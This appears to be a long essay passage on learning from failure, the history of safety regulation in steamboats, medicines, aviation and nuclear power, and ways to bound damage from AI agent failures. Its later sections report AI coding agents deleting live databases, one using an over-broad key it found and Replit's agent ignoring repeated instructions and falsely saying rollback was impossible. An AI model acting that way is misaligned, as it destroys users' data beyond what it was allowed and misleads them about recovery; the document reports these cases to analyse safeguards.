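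Delay can also make a repairable harm almost permanent. Farmers who sprayed arsenic on their orchards saw larger crops straight away, so they kept spraying despite repeated warnings about the soil. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the 1920s some orchard soils held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and farmers struggled to keep young trees alive. Decades later, earlier spraying was still harming rice in parts of the Mississippi Valley.

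Some AI failures are obvious at once, as when a system deletes a customer's files, but others could stay hidden for years. An AI model might write software with a security flaw that no attacker finds until thousands of companies have installed it, or give slightly bad advice that nobody compares with anything better. By the time people notice one model's failures, several successors with the same weakness may already be in use.

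Evidence can also be hard to interpret even when it arrives promptly. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of a police force that changes its tactics and sees crime fall. The new tactics may have caused the fall, or an improving economy may have. A company that deploys an AI system while changing its staff and procedures will have the same difficulty working out what caused a failure.

When evidence comes slowly, a group can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project developed several methods of enriching uranium in parallel because it had no time to try them in turn. An industry with many rival firms does something similar without planning to. But a group that runs several trials at once also takes several risks, so it must still be able to survive the failure of each trial.

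### Do small failures teach best?

If large failures can leave nobody to learn from them, it makes sense to learn from small ones. Sitkin (1992) called this "the strategy of small losses" in *Learning Through Failure*. According to Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, the management scholar Amy Edmondson later borrowed his idea of an intelligent failure, one that produces new knowledge because nobody could have known the right answer beforehand.

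Some evidence for the strategy comes from drug research. In *Fail often, fail big, and fail fast*, Khanna, Güler and Nerkar (2015) asked whether firms learn from small failures in experiments, which they measured by counting the patents that firms chose not to renew. They followed 97 drug companies from 1980 to 2002 and found that more small failures went with fewer but better new patents, judged by how often later patents cited them. This is a correlation, though interviews suggested that learning was behind it.

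*Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that launch organisations learned more from failure than from success, but its result for small failures was less encouraging. The study covered more than 4,600 rocket and satellite launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426, or about 9%, failed. Madsen and Desai chose launches because it is usually clear whether one has failed. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing again, and found that organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89% of the knowledge from failures a year later, but only 34% of the knowledge from successes.

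Organisations also learned less from small failures and near misses than from large failures. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The space shuttle Atlantis had one in 2002, when a piece of foam insulation came off during launch and, according to the University of Colorado Denver, damaged one of its booster rockets. NASA counted the mission as a success and investigated very little. Foam came off again when Columbia launched in 2003, and this time the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned about the foam from the Atlantis flight, with little harm done.

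The statistical part of this evidence may be much weaker than it looks. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the standard method in this field, which they say Madsen and Desai used, can produce evidence of learning where there is none. If an organisation's launches fail at random and we group them by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes ending in one failure. Within each group, the failure therefore comes when the count of past successes is highest. As a result, a model that includes both counts will tend to link past successes with more failure and past failures with less, even though no learning has taken place.

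Bennett and Snyder confirmed this with randomly generated data, where a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so closer to half the time. They then applied a better method to liver transplants and found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation made another failure more likely. They did not rerun Madsen and Desai's launch study, and the extra variables in a real study can reduce the problem, so its conclusions may still be right. But the 89% and 34% figures deserve little weight until somebody checks them with a method that keeps false alarms near the expected rate on random data.

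An industry can also improve without any of its firms learning, through the process of selection that Alchian described. The Space Review found that new launch companies failed on 57% of their second flights but 33% of their third. It attributes this improvement at least as much to firms going out of business after a second failure as to learning by those that remained.

Evidence beyond the launch statistics also suggests that people neglect small failures. Bennett and Snyder quote a study by Anita Tucker and Edmondson, who watched hospital nurses deal with daily problems and found that the hospitals were not learning from those problems. Fear of blame may explain some of this, since staff who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet. Executives told Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% of them as if they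 did.

Other failures go unnoticed because luck prevents the harm. Kristina Dahlin and colleagues call flawed processes that still end well "spurious successes", according to *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure* (2020), the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of their review. The Atlantis flight was one, and so is a case where a user happens to catch an AI system's dangerous mistake.

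Near misses are also less useful for learning because the seller loses nothing. Nobody claims damages, no buyer leaves, and rivals never hear of the event, so market correction doesn't begin. Large failures get attention because of the harm they do, but they may leave nobody to learn from them. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators could do much better if they expected errors and decided beforehand how to catch and correct them, instead of waiting for a failure too large to ignore.

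## How did industries with catastrophic accidents move from market to regulatory discipline?

Governments often regulated an industry only after a failure too large to ignore. In the usual story, only the market disciplines the industry at first, then a disaster kills many people and public outcry forces the legislature to act. The new law brings regulatory discipline, meaning rules, licences and inspections that apply before harm occurs, whereas the market's penalties come afterwards.

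Steam boilers, medicines, aviation and nuclear power in the United States all partly fit this pattern. To judge how closely each industry fits, we need to know how much harm one accident could do, what it cost the firm responsible, who learned from it, and what rule or organisation followed.

### Steam boilers

On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded as it was leaving a raft near Cincinnati. More than 300 people were probably aboard, and 117 survived, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress had refused for years to regulate steamboats, but within three months it passed the first federal safety law.

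The 1838 Steamboat Act relied heavily on lawsuits. It treated a boiler explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too few assets to pay damages (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). The Act also required inspections twice a year but set no standard for them. Inspectors' only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

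Langlois and colleagues tested whether steamboats had become more dangerous without regulation by estimating explosions and deaths per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They estimated that explosions fell from about 44 per billion person-miles in the late 1820s to about 9 in 1847 to 1851, a drop of 80% before any effective regulation. Much of the improvement came from craftsmen who made small changes to boilers and engines. One important device was the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was docked. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat docked, while the fires kept burning, and most explosions happened at or near docks.

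Newspaper readers would not have noticed the improvement. The risk per mile roughly halved, but travel grew about seventeenfold over the same period, so annual deaths from explosions rose from about 18 to more than 160. The public responds to the number of deaths, which can rise even as an industry becomes safer.

Some of the learning came from deliberate experiments. After a steamboat explosion killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry without hurting anyone, and disproved the belief that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion. But the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and people on the rivers remained confused about the causes. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the report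 in an edition of 10,000.

Congress tried again in 1852. The new law created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government. Each year, inspectors had to test every boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Cold water stores little energy, so a weak boiler would crack during the test instead of exploding on the river. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots.

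Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a large one from the 1852 law. In 1853 the explosion rate was 77% below the level projected from the earlier trend, but by 1860 it was only 42% below. The law seems to have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on eight years of data after the law and because the doctor pump had spread shortly before the law passed.

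### Insurers as boiler inspectors

Steamboat disasters continued after federal inspection began. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people. Factory boilers had no federal inspectors. In 1866 a group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who thought that explosions were preventable, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) to sell inspection and insurance together. Many boiler owners at the time regarded explosions as acts of God, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*.

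HSB's inspectors had a better incentive than those of 1838, because their employer paid the claim if a boiler they had passed blew up. Fitch, an actuary, reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection took about half of all boiler insurance premiums by 1916. He also reported that inspectors had found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 as dangerous. He thought that cutting inspection would raise claims by more than it saved. But Fitch worked in the business, and he did not compare inspected boilers with similar uninspected ones.

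Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers usually covered only about $5,000 per boiler, so their losses were bounded even when the damage was not. In 1905 a boiler explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people in Brockton, Massachusetts, and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Fitch thought that predicting such catastrophes was as hopeless as predicting earthquakes, and that good inspection was the best protection.

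Insurance also left gaps. Most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, and their boilers exploded often. Fitch noted fewer explosions after the federal Interstate Commerce Commission began to control the design and inspection of locomotive boilers. Elsewhere, engineers wrote the rules and states gave them legal force. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers drafted boiler rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, and in 1914 it published a national code, although some boiler manufacturers objected to its pressure limits (ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*). HSB helped write the code, which engineers in more than 100 countries now use, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014).

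### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had been taking as tablets. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

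Customers could not have forced a correction by buying elsewhere, because they had no way to judge the product's safety before taking it, and many who found out were dying. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff went from town to town and recovered most of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. Their legal ground was that the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. The company paid a fine of $26,100, roughly $250 for each death, and stayed in business.

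A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Thalidomide tested that law. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It damaged embryos, so the harm became visible only when the babies were born months later. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, it had injured about 10,000 babies worldwide.

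In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and Merrell never got approval. Loose rules for testing let the company give samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, but the country had fewer than 20 known cases of thalidomide injury. The 1938 law therefore protected Americans much better than the market protected Germans.

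Congress tightened the law anyway, with 1962 amendments that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe, wait for the FDA's explicit approval, and follow stricter rules on testing drugs in people. Effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide's harm, since the drug worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry's prices and claims for years, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass a law he had wanted for other purposes.

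The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without noticeably raising their quality. Critics replied that the flow had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. If Peltzman was even partly right, some patients died for lack of drugs that a looser system would have produced, and their deaths led to no hearings.

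The testing rules limited the damage from mistakes. A company usually gives a new drug first to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients and then to thousands, so it can stop after harming a few people. But harms that appear only after the trials end, or only in people the trials leave out, can still reach the public.

### Aviation

The first federal aviation law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, was partly the industry's idea. Aircraft makers and airlines thought that passengers, investors and insurers would not trust flying until somebody checked the aeroplanes and pilots. The Act made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Accidents had increased support for the law, but it passed before there was much of a passenger market that could have failed.

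The next large step did follow a disaster. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying in airspace where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. Neither airline could have fixed this by itself, because its planes shared the sky with everyone else's. Congress spent more on air traffic control, and in 1958, after two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, it created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

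Aviation developed its most unusual method of learning after one airline's lesson from a near miss did not reach another. In autumn 1974 a United crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood its clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

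The FAA set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of small failures. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme's reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This arrangement removes much of the fear of blame that keeps people quiet, and it lets airlines learn from their competitors' failures.

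*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces modern aircraft failures to requirements in which designers misjudged what the system would have to cope with. Accidents now seldom come from software that fails to meet its requirements. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. Regulators let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash killed 157 people less than five months later. So even a heavily regulated industry can take too long to act on a failure it has already seen.

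### What do crashes cost airlines?

Economists have tried to measure how much the market punishes unsafe flying, mostly with event studies. These compare a company's share price around the day of a crash with the price predicted from general market movements. The difference is an estimate of what investors think the crash will cost the company.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, also estimated how many passengers an airline would have carried if it had not crashed and compared this with how many it did carry. They found little or no loss of passengers before the United States deregulated airline competition in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Shareholders lost very little compared with the total harm. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall in share value as $4.5 million. They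 put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The fall in share value may be smaller than the lost revenue because an airline that loses passengers also saves some costs.

If a crash kills 100 people and we value each life at $1 million, which is low, the shareholders' loss of $4.5 million is less than 5% of the cost of the deaths. Insurance covers most of the compensation, so the airline pays for it mainly through later premiums.

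Other studies found a stronger penalty. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that share prices fell after a crash only for airlines that were at fault. Higher insurance premiums explained only part of the loss, which suggests that the airline's reputation suffered too. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that when a fatal crash raised doubts about a plane's structure, its manufacturer lost $21.3 million in market value on average. He attributed some of this to market forces rather than to lawsuits or regulators. Airlines are expert buyers that place large orders, so they can probably punish a manufacturer more effectively than passengers can punish an airline.

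Share prices may also be a poor guide to managers' incentives. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, accept that prices move a lot after accidents but argue that these moves give airlines no direct reason to improve safety, because they reflect short-term trading. All these crashes also happened under federal safety rules. If passengers believe that the FAA keeps every airline above a decent standard, one crash gives them little reason to switch, so the studies can't show how passengers would behave without an FAA.

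Competition seems to have had a limited effect on airline safety in either direction. Savage (1999) found that fatality rates on jet airlines kept falling after deregulation. Accident rates fell steeply in the two decades before 1980 but then stayed flat, mainly because safety technology changed little. Elsewhere, Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though it is arguably the most important quality they sell.

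The effect of an airline crash on rivals' share prices depends on the size of the crash. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found signs that some passengers switch to airlines flying the same routes, and that some of the damage spreads to the whole industry. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals gain from crashes with few deaths and lose from crashes with many. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) found a result that fits this pattern. After eight incidents without deaths in the first half of 2024, Boeing's shares fell, while those of its competitors Airbus and Embraer rose.

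After a small accident, the market rewards the failed firm's competitors, as market correction should, but after a large one it punishes careful and careless firms together. Large accidents therefore weaken each firm's reward for its own care, but give every firm a reason to worry about how its competitors behave.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power was regulated from the start. The government had a monopoly on the technology until 1954, and from then on a company needed a federal licence to build a reactor. The question of who would pay for a large accident came up before the first big commercial plant opened. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them.

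The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved the companies' problem by capping their liability. Victims could claim from the $60 million of private cover and then from $500 million of government money, and the reactor's owner owed nothing beyond that. The cap encouraged private investment, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

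Later amendments replaced the government's money with the industry's. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes how the two layers now work:

- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, the most available.
- If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor of at least 100 megawatts pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million each.

The United States has 95 such reactors, so the second layer can raise about $15 billion, and the two layers together $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge takes the total above $16 billion. The second layer is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it only after an accident. They can pay in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor, which makes it unlikely that one plant's accident would bankrupt the others.

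An accident that did $2 billion of harm to the public would use up the $500 million policy and leave $1.5 billion to divide among the reactors, or about $16 million each. If the harm reached $15.5 billion, each reactor would pay the full $158 million. At $100 billion, each would pay the same amount plus the surcharge, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover the remaining $84 billion or so. Harm on that scale is plausible. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster at about ¥8 trillion, or some $70 billion, more than four times the American pool.

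*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that the cap limits what the nuclear industry pays after an accident but not what the accident destroys. The cap also weakens an owner's incentive to take care, because beyond the first $500 million, the owner of the damaged reactor pays victims no more than any other reactor owner does. But sharing these payments gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, and owners know much more about reactors than insurance companies do.

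### Three Mile Island and INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

The accident did little harm to the public, as a thick containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Morone and Woodhouse report that people within fifty miles received an average dose equal to less than 1% of their normal yearly background radiation, and they compare the accident, in safety terms, to a car crash. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, a small part of the available coverage. But the owner lost a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion and took until 1993.

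An airline crash mostly harms passengers and costs shareholders comparatively little. At Three Mile Island, most of the harm fell on the owner, because the containment limited the damage to outsiders but did not protect the owner's investment. Few accidents have given an industry such a strong reason to improve while doing so little harm to the public.

The industry could have learned the lesson from an earlier incident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos warning that it could happen again, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

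In December 1979 the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share what went wrong. Its inspection teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades private, but it tells executives how their plants compare. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut them all down.

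American plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Rees thought INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained privately about poor management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning report to the owner's board, and the top executives left.

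INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for years. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

### How well does the simple story fit?

Elixir Sulfanilamide best fits the pattern of a catastrophe moving an industry from market to regulatory discipline. Steamboats were already becoming safer before Congress regulated them effectively, the aviation industry asked for its first regulator, and nuclear power had one from the start. Disasters explain when several laws passed better than what the laws contained, as with the 1962 drug amendments.

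HSB and INPO, both private organisations, did much of the inspecting that the story attributes to regulators. Their inspectors had the technical knowledge to find faults and worked for organisations that stood to lose from an accident. The inspectors of 1838 had a federal court's authority but lost nothing if a boiler blew up. Private inspection still relied, for the most part, on governments to deal with owners who stayed out or ignored its advice. Governments did this through state boiler codes, the rules for locomotives and the NRC's power to close plants.

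Several of the most useful measures let people find a fault while its consequences were still small. The water test cracked weak boilers harmlessly, early drug trials exposed only a few volunteers, and NASA collected reports from pilots who had survived their mistakes. Containment buildings instead limit the harm after a reactor has failed. Before any commercial reactor had melted down, designers had to decide what such a building should withstand.

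None of these industries has had an accident that left the United States unable to respond. The worst, the *Sultana*, killed more than 1,800 people, but the country still had its engineers, courts and Congress, and thousands of other boilers to study. Regulators could therefore get much wrong at first and still correct it. The 1838 steamboat law failed for 14 years before Congress replaced it, and hundreds died in explosions during that time.

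## What keeps the damage from one AI failure bounded?

Boiler inspectors and drug regulators found ways to limit the damage from a failure. Companies that use AI have their own methods, and a rough calculation shows how much each method can limit the damage.

### A worst-case estimate

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Suppose an online shop uses one to handle refunds, and after a faulty update it starts refunding $50 to customers who are owed nothing. It does this 200 times an hour for six hours before someone notices and switches it off. The shop loses $50 × 200 × 6 = $60,000, which many shops could survive.

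Now suppose that the shop bought the agent from a software company with 2,000 similar clients, and that all of them received the same update. Together they lose $120 million. The general formula is:

Worst case = (loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it × installations sharing the fault) + harm that nobody can undo

The last term covers damage that money can't reverse, such as the agent emailing customers' home addresses to strangers.

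No shop loses more than $60,000. But if the software company has only $10 million and no insurance, it is judgment-proof, and shops that sue it will recover about eight cents for each dollar they lost.

The formula gives an upper bound only if every number in it is a maximum. If the usual refund is $50 but the agent can approve up to $5,000, the worst case for one shop is $6 million. The rate can also rise, because customers who discover that the agent pays everybody may tell their friends. And few people complain about money they shouldn't have received, so the error could easily go unnoticed for six weeks instead of six hours.

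### How companies limit the damage

The shop can limit the loss per action by giving the agent narrow permissions, but someone has to choose them. If the agent's access key works only for refunds of up to $50, the agent can't empty the shop's bank account with one mistaken action.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took a single command and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS stored its data with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent had found a key on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower keys but had not made it obvious which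 one to pick. Its dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent used an older route that deleted data at once.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently all of it. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the older route. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Limiting the agent's speed would not have helped PocketOS, because one action did all the damage.

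Another option is to have a person approve each action. The main difficulty is that people stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless.

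In a more worrying test described by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter stopped 89%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the filter the default, so it had an interest in them, but the decline over a session is plausible. An approver would have 18 seconds to check each of the refund agent's refunds. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people do check when the questions are few and important. The shop would do better to require approval only for unusually large refunds.

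The filter still missed 116 dangerous commands, about one in nine. It would greatly reduce the average loss but not the worst possible loss, because the one command that deletes everything might be among those it misses. Approval also takes time. Anthropic reports that business users who use the filter complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because more productive users are more likely to turn it on. Companies buy agents for their speed, so they always have a reason to remove limits that slow the agents down.

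A spending cap limits the loss however fast the agent works. A shop that normally refunds $3,000 a day might set a daily cap of $5,000. The faulty agent would reach it within half an hour, and 2,000 shops would lose at most $10 million that day instead of $120 million. The cap can't be much lower without blocking legitimate refunds. It works only if reaching it stops the agent automatically, and it doesn't limit harm other than payments.

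The software company can limit how many shops install the update at first by releasing it in stages. If it sends the update to 20 shops and waits a day before continuing, the six-hour fault costs $1.2 million. A staged release doesn't help if the fault appears only later, for instance during the Christmas sales. It also doesn't help if the fault is in another company's AI model and that company changes the model for everyone at once.

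Monitoring can shorten a failure, but people are often too slow to do the monitoring themselves. In one case, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's 48,000 files in less than two minutes (TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). At that speed, only an automatic alarm that also stops the agent is much use.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, reduces irreversible harm, but it depends on working backups. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release. The backup had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*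 that in July an agent had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Most of what agents do can be reversed. In research summarised by the software vendor Cosmic, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would do something irreversible about every 38 minutes. Most of these actions would presumably be harmless, like sending a correct email.

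### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had several of these limits, and they all failed on the same morning. Its software, which used no modern AI, automatically split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, investigated the failure. According to its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code that reused the setting that once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

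On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, because Knight had moved its share counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $115 a trade. The loss per trade was little more than twice the refund agent's error, but the total was large because Knight was making more than five million trades an hour. The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

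Knight had released the code in stages from 27 July, but the exchange programme it served began only on 1 August, so the early stages could not expose the mistake. No second technician checked the work. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

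Knight also had an earlier, smaller failure to learn from. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data after a weekend drill. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The federal rule requiring controls against such orders had already taken effect, so neither a survivable loss nor regulation was enough to prevent the larger loss.

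The market responded afterwards. Trading on one of Knight's systems fell 44% in August, according to *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012). Five days after the failure, Knight announced a $400 million rescue that gave the new investors shares worth about 73% of the company, and said that without the money its ability to keep operating would have been in doubt (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and within a year it had merged with another trading firm. The damage was therefore bounded for the stock market but not for Knight, which survived only because investors were willing to put in money within days.

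### Replit, 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with a coding agent made by the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. These instructions did not remove the agent's permission to delete the data. Lemkin had also not realised that Replit used a single database for both testing and live data.

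The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, according to The Stack. Even when a backup is sound, users may give up on it if they ask the agent that caused the damage whether it can be restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund (NDTV). Within days the company began to separate test databases from live ones. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr thought these changes addressed most of its problems, but doubted that they could enforce a real freeze on code changes.

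Replit has kept the test and live databases separate, and its *Development and production* states that the agent can't modify the live one. Changes the agent makes to the test database's structure still reach the live database if the user approves them when publishing the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, so the last safeguard is again a person reading a warning. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can also restore the live database to any second in the past seven days by default, or up to 28 days on more expensive plans. This may not help users who notice the damage later or have switched the feature off.

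A rollback usually works while the effects of a mistake stay inside a system that one company controls. Lemkin could recover his data because a copy existed and the deletion had affected nobody else. Knight had traded with outside parties, and it had to take a loss selling the shares it had bought by accident. The refund agent falls between these cases, since the shops could ask for their money back and some customers would return it.

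Replit corrected its product quickly after a failure that did it very little harm. Other companies learned less from the failure. Nine months later, Railway still had a route through which an agent could immediately delete a live database, and it closed that route only after one of its own customers was harmed.

### Which common uses are bounded?

Drafting is probably the safest common use of AI. A person asks for a letter, reads it and decides whether to send it, so letters can't go out faster than people read them, and a bad draft mostly wastes the time of the person who asked for it. Many people send drafts they have not read carefully, but each mistake stays separate from the others.

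Search is less safe, because one wrong answer can reach many readers and harm someone who never sees it. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, has sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false claims in Google's AI search summaries. Google could pay that sum, but the installer might not survive losing its customers while it waits for a verdict.

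In customer service, the possible damage depends mainly on whether the system only answers questions or also acts. Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions, so it could cost the airline only what a tribunal made it honour, one passenger at a time. An agent that issues refunds spends the company's money directly, so its worst case depends mostly on the permissions and spending cap the company sets.

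Code that a person reviews before release is well protected if the software's job is harmless, because developers can test it, send it to a few users first and restore the old version. But the estimate then has to count every copy of the finished software, which may be in the millions, and a hidden security flaw can remain in all of them for years. Reviewers also get tired, as people who approve commands do. The worst case depends more on what the software controls than on who wrote it. Human programmers wrote the trading code that nearly destroyed Knight, whereas a mistake in a photo app does little damage.

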